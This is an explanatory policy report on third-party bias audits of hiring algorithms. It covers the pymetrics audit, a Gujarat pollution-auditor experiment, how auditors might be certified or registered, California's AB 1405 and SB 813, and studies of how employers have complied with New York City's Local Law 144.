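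The contract, signed in March 2020, let the researchers publish results that reflected badly on pymetrics. Pymetrics could review drafts, but the researchers had the final say. They had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, a practice they borrowed from cybersecurity. To keep their test methods secret, they asked only general questions when they met pymetrics staff and did not explain why they wanted particular data.

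*Algorithm Audits* records that they also published the contract, the budget and an agreement in which Wilson promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors. That promise protected the company's secrets, but protecting the audit's independence would have required a promise not to work for pymetrics itself.

The researchers reported five findings:

- The source code correctly applied the four-fifths rule to two gender groups and five racial and ethnic groups.
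- Pymetrics used demographic data only to test the models, not to train them.
- The researchers could not trick the code into approving a biased model, even with fabricated training data.
- The software did not stop an employee from releasing a model without testing it for bias. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable.
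- Pymetrics filled gaps in applicants' game results with the median value. Some groups had more gaps than others, but other ways of filling them did not substantially change the results of the bias tests.

The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to limitations they listed at length. They assumed that pymetrics was acting in good faith, which Engler advises auditors not to do. Five of the eight code notebooks they examined were chosen at random, but by pymetrics. They could not directly check whether the people in pymetrics' test data resembled real applicants, and relied partly on an internal company study. They did watch an employee build and release a model, to confirm that the code they had examined was the code in use.

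Raji and colleagues object that pymetrics compromised the audit's independence by helping to frame the questions. Before starting, the researchers had agreed not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or to test combined groups such as Black men. Wilson and colleagues explain that pymetrics was interested in combined groups, but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that US regulators did not recognise. That may be a good reason, but an auditor working for applicants would at least have wanted to calculate the figures. The agreed question also limited what the audit could show, because pymetrics promised to satisfy the four-fifths rule at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles. A pass is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an employer interviewed only the top tenth.

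Publishing the audit also drew the researchers closer to the company. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues wrote the original report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, without pymetrics, but at the company's request they removed a section on how it trains its models. Four pymetrics employees, including Frida Polli, then joined the academic paper as co-authors. According to the paper, these employees contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. Readers might still wonder how freely the researchers could criticise their co-authors.

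The contract handled the fee and publication well, but scope much less well. It could not prevent opinion shopping, because pymetrics was free to approach another auditor if it disliked the terms. Wilson and colleagues hoped their example would encourage more companies to volunteer, a hope that gives researchers some reason to keep audits tolerable for the company.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

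The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

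The system already had safeguards. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

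The researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups. In one group, plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
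4. In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings that the researchers compared falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The changes reduced the share of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

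Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed group, which could no longer choose or pay their auditors, than at plants that had hired them directly. This suggests that the reform changed how the same firms reported and did not just attract more honest ones.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly by polluting water less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear because the regulator reserved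 its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise their timing. They think the changes depend on one another. A plant could still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire.

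### Would it work for algorithms?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but rechecking a random sample of audits would probably work better for algorithms than for pollution. Pollution changes from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest engineer can get different readings. If the vendor keeps the data and the version of the model that the auditor tested, a second auditor who repeats the calculation should get the same impact ratio. An overseer could repeat a random fifth of these calculations fairly cheaply.

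But the engineers in Gujarat knew what to measure. They and the auditors measured the same pollutant from the same pipe by the same method, and compared it with a limit the law had already set. In the earlier example of two employers who use the same ranking, the impact ratio was 0.92 for one and 0.54 for the other, and both figures are correct. A second auditor who used the first employer's cut-off would confirm the 0.92 and miss the second employer's 0.54. Repeating an audit would catch auditors who lie or make mistakes, but not those who accept a question that suits the client.

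Bonuses for accuracy would do more harm than good where experts disagree. Two honest assessors may rate the severity of the same invasion of privacy differently, one as 2 and the other as 4. If their pay depended on matching another assessor's rating, they would learn to give the most conventional answer. Bonuses should therefore depend only on questions with a known answer, such as whether the auditor included every applicant.

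An overseer could test auditors by giving them models with known faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An overseer could give auditors a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges, for example. Auditors who missed the fault would fail a fair test, whatever their theory of fairness. The test would not show whether they could also recognise a harm that the overseer had not thought of.

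The flat fee would be harder to copy because textile plants are fairly similar, while one vendor may have a single model and another hundreds. An overseer would need a scale of fees. Random assignment also requires enough auditors who can all do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing standard work in the first year.

Honest audits reduced pollution only because the regulator used them. If a vendor can comply with the law whatever its impact ratio, as in New York City, a more truthful audit gives it no legal reason to change its program, though embarrassment might be enough to make some vendors do so.

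Gujarat's regulator adopted the reform across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and the plants pay a fixed amount. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes the adoption partly to local conditions, including court supervision, active citizens and broad agreement that the old audits had failed. Vendors of hiring software have not agreed that their own audits have failed, and those who can now choose a lenient auditor would lose that option under a similar reform.

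### Who should appoint and pay?

Raji and colleagues conclude that clients should ideally neither choose auditors nor pay them directly. They suggest that a regulator or accreditation body could choose the auditor, or that the money could come from a central fund. Policymakers have often accepted much less. In the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, for example, the "independent" auditor was one that the company itself chose and paid. The main remedies deal with different problems:

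| Remedy | Dependence on fees | Auditing one's own advice | Client control of scope and publication | Opinion shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on consulting for audit clients | Reduces it | Prevents it | No effect | Little effect |
| Compulsory rotation | Limits it to a few years | Little effect | No effect | May give clients more chances to shop |
| Central assignment and payment | Removes most of it | Little effect without a consulting ban | Helps only if someone other than the client also sets the scope | Prevents it |
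| Public overseer | Can punish auditors who give in to it | Can enforce a ban | Can set minimum rules | Makes leniency riskier |

A ban on consulting by auditors is the easiest reform to introduce because it needs no new fund or agency. It would hurt small firms, which may need both auditing and consulting work to survive, and could leave auditing to large firms.

The evidence for rotation is weaker. Inspectors do seem to become more lenient with companies they know, according to an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits. But auditors need time to learn how a complicated company works, and a new one may miss things the old one would have noticed. US law requires accounting firms to rotate the partner who leads an audit. One study of this rule that Raji and colleagues cite found few benefits, although companies corrected their accounts more often in the first two years after a change. Gujarat's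 three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, presumably because each new auditor still wanted the plant's money.

Central assignment addresses more of the problem than the other remedies and has the best experimental support, but it gives a lot of power to whoever assigns the auditors. An official who chose them by hand could favour friends or lenient firms, so random selection from a list of qualified auditors would be safer. Vendors could still pay for the system through a fixed charge, as plants do in Gujarat, provided the charge did not depend on the audit's result.

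Raji and colleagues use the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after Enron collapsed, as a model for an overseer. They cite evidence that financial auditors whom the board could inspect did better work than those it could not. But Engler says the board has made little use of its powers and its effect on the market is uncertain. An overseer would probably do the most good by repeating some of the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. If it only wrote rules about independence, auditors might comply and still pass everyone.

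### Do advisers find more?

All these remedies put distance between the auditor and the client, which has drawbacks. Hasan and colleagues argue that assessors can work with a client more openly than auditors can, and can adapt the work to the product. Assessors can also look for risks that no audit criteria cover and help the client deal with them. An engineer may tell an assessor about a doubtful shortcut in the code, but not an auditor whose report could shut the product down.

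The HireVue and pymetrics audits give this argument some support. ORCAA worked closely with HireVue and its stakeholders, and reported the problem with short answers, which HireVue then fixed. Northeastern's team kept its distance from pymetrics and mostly confirmed that the code did what the company said. But the two teams examined different products and asked different questions, so the comparison proves little. Nobody seems to have given advisers and independent auditors the same system to see who finds more.

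Even if advisers find more problems, they report them to the client, who may do nothing and tell nobody. In Gujarat, every audit report included recommendations to the plant for controlling pollution, but under the old system the regulator had no pollution readings it could trust. An auditor's independence is most useful for making sure that other people hear about a problem, whereas an adviser's knowledge of the client helps most in finding it.

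The vendor could therefore use both a consultancy and an auditor, as long as they are different firms. The consultancy would look for harms and help to fix them. An auditor appointed by someone else would later receive the consultancy's list of harms and ask what the vendor had done about each one. The vendor might respond by asking its consultants to put less in writing. To discourage this, the audit criteria could require a written risk assessment, as Lam and colleagues' criteria already do, and the auditor could interview the consultants as well as read their report.

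## Who is qualified to audit, and who checks the auditors?

An overseer who assigned auditors to vendors at random would need a list of qualified auditors, and someone would have to decide who belonged on it. In most places a firm can start selling algorithm audits without an exam or a licence. Its clients often can't judge its work, since a lack of expertise is one reason they hire outsiders. Job applicants are even less able to judge it, because they seldom see the report.

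### What an auditor needs to know

For their 2025 paper, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who audit or evaluate AI systems, write technical standards, or train and certify auditors. The interviewees broadly agreed that auditors need three kinds of expertise. They need technical knowledge, especially of statistics and data science, to test a system and interpret the results. They need to know the law well enough to turn its requirements into technical specifications. They also need experience in risk management, which Groves and colleagues describe as identifying and reducing threats to a company's goals. Interviewees doubted that one person could have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to generalists who know a little of each.

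Suppose such a team audits the résumé-ranking program. The data scientist calculates the impact ratio, and the lawyer confirms that the calculation covers the groups named in the law. Both could do their jobs well and still accept the ratio of 0.92, because neither job requires asking how far down the list recruiters look. A colleague who knew how employers hire would probably ask, and might find the employer whose ratio was 0.54. A risk manager might ask too, but someone trained to protect the company could treat unfair rejections as a minor problem as long as nobody sues.

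Some interviewees wanted teams to include social scientists as well. "You cannot code for a world you don't understand," one of them said. Groves and colleagues give the example of software that allocates housing, where a sociologist who has studied housing discrimination could help the team decide which fairness tests to run.

A small firm may not be able to afford all these specialists. The specialists must also understand one another. If a lawyer cannot explain a legal doctrine to the data scientist, the data scientist may measure the wrong thing. A team that is good at auditing one kind of system may also be poor at auditing another. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

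The interviewees agreed on the skills auditors need, but not on what auditors should do with them. They named a wide range of methods and even disagreed about what counts as an evaluation. Some had a commercial interest in the answers, and many suggested their own organisation when asked who should certify auditors. Fifteen interviews also cannot show how common a view is among auditors.

### What auditors said in 2022

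Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini had earlier questioned a larger group for *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022). They listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved or related to algorithm audits, interviewed ten leading figures, and received 152 responses to an anonymous survey. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit, and most of the others were researchers and advocates. Of the 152, 90 were in the United States.

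The auditors had few methods in common. Just 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools. About 77% checked a system's accuracy and fairness statistically, but only 51% checked whether people had a working way to report harm. Outsiders could not easily judge the quality of their work. When Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and only four linked to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements with clients.

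Respondents also disagreed about what competent work involves. The survey asked whether bias audits should focus on unequal outcomes and ignore the system's code and methods. Among all respondents, 74% disagreed, but only 33% of in-house auditors and 38% of third-party auditors did. The two auditor groups had only 12 and 11 members, so their exact percentages mean little, but an exam for auditors would be hard to write while they disagree about whether they need to examine the code.

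Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations:

1. Require the owners and operators of AI systems to have independent audits against clear standards.
2. Tell people when an algorithm helps to make decisions about them.
3. Require disclosure of the main audit findings so that other experts can review them.
4. Consider real-world harm in audits, and set up standard ways to report and respond to it.
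5. Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
6. Evaluate auditors formally, and perhaps accredit them.

Among respondents, 95% supported compulsory audits and 82% wanted the law to require some disclosure of results. Accreditation was much less popular, with 75 respondents ranking it last of 13 possible regulatory measures.

Three years later, nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. Opinion may have changed as the market grew, but the two results are compatible even if it didn't. A person can think accreditation is useful and still rank it below a law that requires audits, since accredited auditors are not much use if nobody has to hire them. The samples also differed, as most of the 2022 respondents were not auditors and the later study included people who sell credentials.

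The 2022 survey also found that auditors could earn a reputation without any credential. When respondents named the best auditors, everyone mentioned by more than one person had published at least one audit. Cathy O'Neil received nine mentions, and Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Deborah Raji received six each. Buolamwini and Raji helped write the survey, which may have made respondents more likely to think of them. Still, unlike a certificate, a published audit lets other experts check the auditor's work.

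### Three ways to check an auditor

People often use "certification" and "accreditation" interchangeably, but they involve different checks, and registration with a state is different again:

| | Who is checked | Who does the checking | What happens beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | An individual auditor | A training or professional body | Usually a course and an exam |
| Accreditation | A firm that audits or certifies others | Usually a national accreditation body | An assessment of the firm's competence against a standard |
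| Registration | Anyone who wants to do a certain kind of audit | A government agency | May be no more than a form and a fee |

Several organisations already certify individuals. BABL AI and ForHumanity train auditors under their own programmes, and the International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a certificate in AI governance. A certificate can show that its holder has learned some statistics and law, but clients who cannot judge an auditor may also be unable to judge the body that certified the auditor. An interviewee with a stake in certification admitted to Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability, and that it is hard to tell which are which.

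Experienced auditors may not bother to get certified because they already have clients. If only newcomers take the exam, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. A general certificate can also make its holder overconfident. Someone who has learned to audit hiring software might approve a bank's lending model without knowing the rules for banks. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, and one interviewee suggested different levels for beginners and experienced auditors. That would help, though an exam on a particular technology may soon be out of date.

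Accreditation applies to the firm, so it fits the preference for teams better. The usual accreditation body in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits medical laboratories, among others. One interviewee wanted it to accredit AI assurance firms too. But an accreditation body needs a standard to assess firms against, and most kinds of algorithm audit have no agreed standard.

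ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is such a standard for management certificates. It sets requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001. An accreditation body can use it to check the certifier, which checks the vendor's policies and processes. This should make it harder for an incompetent firm to sell certificates. But it does not widen what a management certificate covers, so an accredited certifier could still miss the ratio of 0.54.

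The British government has begun with individual auditors. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance, it planned to bring together a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and work on a skills framework, as groundwork for professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. This approach is slow, and a voluntary code will not stop anyone from selling bad audits in the meantime, but it would work out what auditors should know before certifying them.

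### California's two laws

California went further on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors and said that recent incidents had reinforced the need for safeguards, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register, and SB 813 creates a voluntary status for auditors the state considers expert.

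Under AB 1405, California's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. An earlier version covered only audits required by state law. The broader final wording matters because, according to the legislature's analysis, the state had not yet enacted a requirement for independent third-party AI audits.

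If the vendor paid a firm to check whether its bias-testing procedures satisfied a California discrimination law, the firm would probably have to register, even though the audit was voluntary. A consultancy that only listed possible harms and gave advice would probably not have to register. Neither would a journalist who sent the program fictitious résumés, because the journalist would not be examining the vendor's internal controls. University researchers who examined those controls for free are a harder case, because the ban covers conducting such an audit as well as selling one.

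To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, a list of the laws it audits under, any credentials it holds, and a description of its methods and the evidence that they work. It doesn't have to hold a credential or pass an exam. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Most of the law's requirements apply once an auditor is on the register. The people assigned to an audit must "collectively possess" the necessary knowledge and skills. Groves and colleagues' interviewees also looked for competence in the team. Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, as the client's employee, had a substantial role in the subject of the audit within the past 12 months. They must keep their evidence for ten years, and their reports must list anything within the scope that they did not examine and any important gaps in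 their access. ORCAA had already done much of this voluntarily in its report on HireVue.

The final law has weaker rules on auditor independence than an earlier version of the bill. The earlier version banned auditors from accepting a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the final law bans individuals from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. Clients may still choose and pay their auditors.

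Enforcement depends largely on complaints. The agency may investigate after someone reports a violation, and can strike an auditor off after giving it a chance to correct the violation. But the audit report goes to the client, who has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor, and the law does not require anyone to show it to applicants. The auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation, are therefore the most likely source of complaints. The law does not provide for random rechecks like those in Gujarat.

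Licensed accountants must register, but California will treat them as meeting its rules on reports, independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards. If one breaks the law, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. This spares accountants a second set of rules, which the board had worried about in an earlier version of the bill. But an accounting firm and another kind of firm doing identical audits will answer to different bodies, and the board will have to judge work that may involve more statistics than accounting.

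SB 813 places more requirements on auditors but does not oblige anyone to use them. By 1 January 2028 the same agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical staff, and is free of the client's control. Designated organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

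The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing a designated organisation, for example over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity. Each organisation will report every year on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the criteria. Those engineers know the technology, but their employers will be the auditors' clients, so the agency will need to watch for criteria that suit the companies.

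A designation would mean that the state had judged a firm competent, whereas a registration number means only that the firm has filed its details and accepted certain duties. The vendor could still hire a registered firm without the designation, or no firm at all, since SB 813 does not require anyone to have an audit, according to GovBuddy's text. The main incentive to get an audit is legal. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may consider an audit done to a standard identified under the law, although the audit does not settle the case.

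### The dispute over the laws

The Business Software Alliance (2026), which represents software companies, opposed both bills. Its letter against SB 813 addressed an earlier version that would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. The final law does not create one. The alliance objected to AB 1405 on the grounds that different risks call for different remedies, and an outside audit is not always the right one. It argued that California might settle on a solution before identifying the problem if it set up a general system for auditors first.

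The alliance also called the field immature because it lacked comprehensive standards for audits, rules for auditors' conduct, and enough resources to do the work. It was right about standards, since AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and often they are not. But AB 1405 supplies some rules for auditors' conduct, so a lack of such rules is a poor reason to oppose it. The alliance, whose members include companies that outsiders would audit, preferred impact assessments, which companies can often carry out themselves.

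The campaign group Oakland Privacy supported the register for a more practical reason. It argued that many businesses would soon need risk assessments and did not know how to find someone qualified, so a public list would help them comply. The AI developer Anthropic, another supporter, said the register would help create a supply of qualified auditors. Supporters of SB 813 wanted an independent check on whether safeguards work, so that the public would not have to rely on developers' own reports, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

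Some supporters also stood to gain. *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) reported that BABL AI backed an early version of AB 1405, which would have put competitors at a disadvantage if they had no evidence for their methods. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual audits of major AI developers, and demand for such audits can grow faster than the number of people able to do them.

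### Should anyone be allowed to audit?

When anyone can call themselves an auditor, opinion shopping is easier, and the public may not notice. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on sale. People who assume a product has been checked are unlikely to ask who checked it or how.

Credentials, however, do not guarantee honest work. Gujarat's pollution auditors had to renew their certification regularly, yet many of their readings were false. An exam can exclude people who don't know how to calculate an impact ratio, but it can't stop a competent auditor from withholding the result.

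Credentials can also make auditors more alike, and if they all learn the same method, they may all miss the same harm. A training body has to teach something it can test, so it will probably favour checklists and standard metrics over the skill of noticing, for example, that recruiters only read the first page. Groves and colleagues' interviewees had the same complaint about ISO/IEC 42001, saying that a company could comply by doing very little or an enormous amount.

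Registration fees could hurt small firms most. Before the final amendments, the agency estimated that California's register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. The law lets the agency set fees up to the reasonable cost of administration. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but the fee could put a three-person consultancy out of business. Legislators could prevent this by funding most of the register from general taxation or by basing fees on a firm's revenue.

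Costanza-Chock and colleagues favoured considering accreditation but warned that it should not exclude independent researchers, journalists and community groups. ProPublica's journalists had no auditor's licence when they reported in 2016 that a tool for predicting reoffending falsely flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. A licensing body might have considered them unqualified, and companies would have welcomed a legal reason to dismiss their findings.

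It would therefore be sensible to let only auditors who have shown competence issue audits that companies can use as evidence of legal compliance, since regulators and courts may rely on their conclusions. Everyone else should remain free to test systems and publish what they find, and critics who publish their data and methods can be judged on those. California's definition of a covered audit comes fairly close to this division, but the agency should use its rulemaking power to explicitly exempt unpaid academic research.

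For auditors inside the system, a practical test would be better evidence of competence than a course. Examiners could give each team a hiring model with several planted faults, along with the vendor's documents and a few people to interview. One fault might be in the code, and another might appear only if the team asked how employers use the ranking. A small team without certificates could pass a test that a famous firm failed. Examiners would need new faults every year, since auditors would soon learn the old ones. They would still have to recheck real audits to find out whether firms work as carefully when nobody is testing them.

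## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City made bias audits compulsory without testing or licensing the people who carry them out. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use certain hiring and promotion software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city council passed the law in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection took until April 2023 to finish the detailed rules and began enforcing the law that July. No government had required such audits of commercial software before, so researchers soon began to study what employers and auditors did.

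### Which tools and auditors the law covers

The law covers software that uses machine learning or a similar technique to score, rank, classify or recommend people, if an employer uses the result to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement. The résumé-ranking program produces that kind of result, but under the department's rules an employer needs an audit only if it relies on the ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion, such as a recruiter's opinion.

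Suppose one employer gives the program's score a weight of 40%, and a written test and a recruiter's rating 30% each. That employer needs an audit. A second employer, which gives the score and the recruiter's rating 50% each, doesn't need one because the score doesn't outweigh the rating, even though the score counts for more than it does at the first employer.

A scoring formula is also exempt if a person chose all its inputs and weights, however discriminatory they are. Software that searches a database for people to invite to apply is exempt too, because the law protects only employees up for promotion and people who have applied for a specific job.

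The employer or employment agency is responsible for the audit, and the vendor has no duty under the law. A vendor may still commission an audit and offer it to all its customers. An employer can rely on a shared audit only if it gave the auditor data from its own use of the tool, or if it has never used the tool before.

An auditor is not independent if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit they may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The rules let the client choose and pay the auditor, so a client could engage in opinion shopping, which means looking for an auditor who will give a favourable result. The department keeps no list of approved auditors.

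### What the auditor calculates

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The groups are two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of the two. As in Lam and colleagues' criteria, the auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

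The employer must post these figures on its website, with the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Applicants may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In one of the department's examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Twelve of the 16 Hispanic men score above the median, but only 3 of the 12 Asian women do. The impact ratio for Asian women is 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The employer could publish these results and keep using the tool without breaking the law. It might still break other laws against discrimination, and the published results would be useful to anyone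 who sued.

An employer that skips the audit or does not publish it owes up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use is a separate violation. The law does not penalize employers whose tools have low ratios, so it depends on applicants, journalists and courts to act on the figures.

### How many employers published an audit?

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a determined job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' findings, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a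 notice.

The students found no audit for about 95% of these employers, but that doesn't show that those employers were breaking the law. An employer might not use such software, or might use it in one of the exempt ways. It might have sent its notice by email, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. On the other hand, it might have been unaware of the law, or have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for cases where an outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the law required one. Nobody knows how many employers use covered software, so nobody can calculate what share of them comply.

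The researchers also asked employers directly, with help from the consumer group Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the students had missed, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but used them elsewhere. Most companies in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other employers, such as those of warehouse workers.

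The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports below 0.8. The tools may have been fairly even-handed, but employers with bad results may also have kept them private. For a companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. According to Wright and colleagues, some of these auditors believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

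An employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish its audit, which would give evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. A lawsuit could cost much more than the fine for withholding the audit. Wright and colleagues calculate that the fine could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but only if the department notices.

### What the published audits showed

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law by early November 2024. The six researchers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours searching, because the city keeps no central collection and some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job as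 one audit. These covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Most of the difference between this figure and the earlier count of nine low ratios out of 386 may come from counting audits instead of ratios. At the earlier rate, an audit with 23 ratios would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one low ratio if the ratios were independent. They aren't, and the two studies examined different sets of reports, so this is only a rough check.

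A single low ratio can also be weak evidence of bias. In another of the department's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The exemption for groups under 2% prevents such false alarms, but as a result the smallest groups often get no ratio. Employers in Wright and colleagues' study omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups.

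The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found were all for race or combinations of race and sex, not for sex alone. This is mildly reassuring about sex discrimination, but only for the applicants whose sex the auditors knew.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, and several audits left out far more people than they included.

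Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, above the threshold. Another 500 applicants did not give their sex, and the tool selected 100 of them. The ratio among all 2,500 applicants depends on who those 500 people are:

| The 500 applicants of unknown sex | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.84 for women |
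| All women | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 520 of 1,500 (35%) | 0.69 for women |
| All men | 600 of 1,500 (40%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 0.95 for men |
| 100 selected men and 400 rejected women | 600 of 1,100 (55%) | 420 of 1,400 (30%) | 0.55 for women |

The last three rows are extreme cases, and the truth is probably between them. But an auditor should already be suspicious, because the tool selected only 20% of the people of unknown sex and 46% of everyone else. The tool might, for example, mark down incomplete applications. A reader of the published audit could not notice the gap, because the rules require the employer to report that there were 500 people of unknown sex but not how many of them the tool selected.

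Gerchick and colleagues had the same difficulty, so they considered every possibility from none of the missing people being selected to all of them being selected. In the example, if all 500 were women, the selection rate for women could be from 420 ÷ 1,500 = 28% to 920 ÷ 1,500 = 61%. If the rate for men stayed at 50%, the impact ratio could be from 0.56 to 1.23. Across the published audits that gave the number of missing people, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages count ratios that could have been below 0.8, so they show how little the audits rule out and aren't estimates of how many tools are biased.

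The department forbids auditors to fill the gaps by guessing an applicant's sex or race. The rule is defensible because guesses based on names can be badly wrong in a city as diverse as New York. According to Groves and colleagues, some auditors guess anyway. One described a client that had no data on sex and assumed its applicants were half men and half women, because the US population is. An auditor can calculate a precise-looking impact ratio from invented labels, but it gives no information about the tool.

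The data are missing partly because the law requires so little information about the people left out. But the rules set only minimum requirements, so auditors could publish the selection rate for people of unknown sex or race, and give a range for each ratio, without waiting for a new law.

### Other employers' applicants, and invented ones

The rules normally require *historical data*, which employers collect while using the tool on real applicants. An auditor may combine data from several employers, even if they hired for different jobs. Three-quarters of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found used historical data, but the researchers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report.

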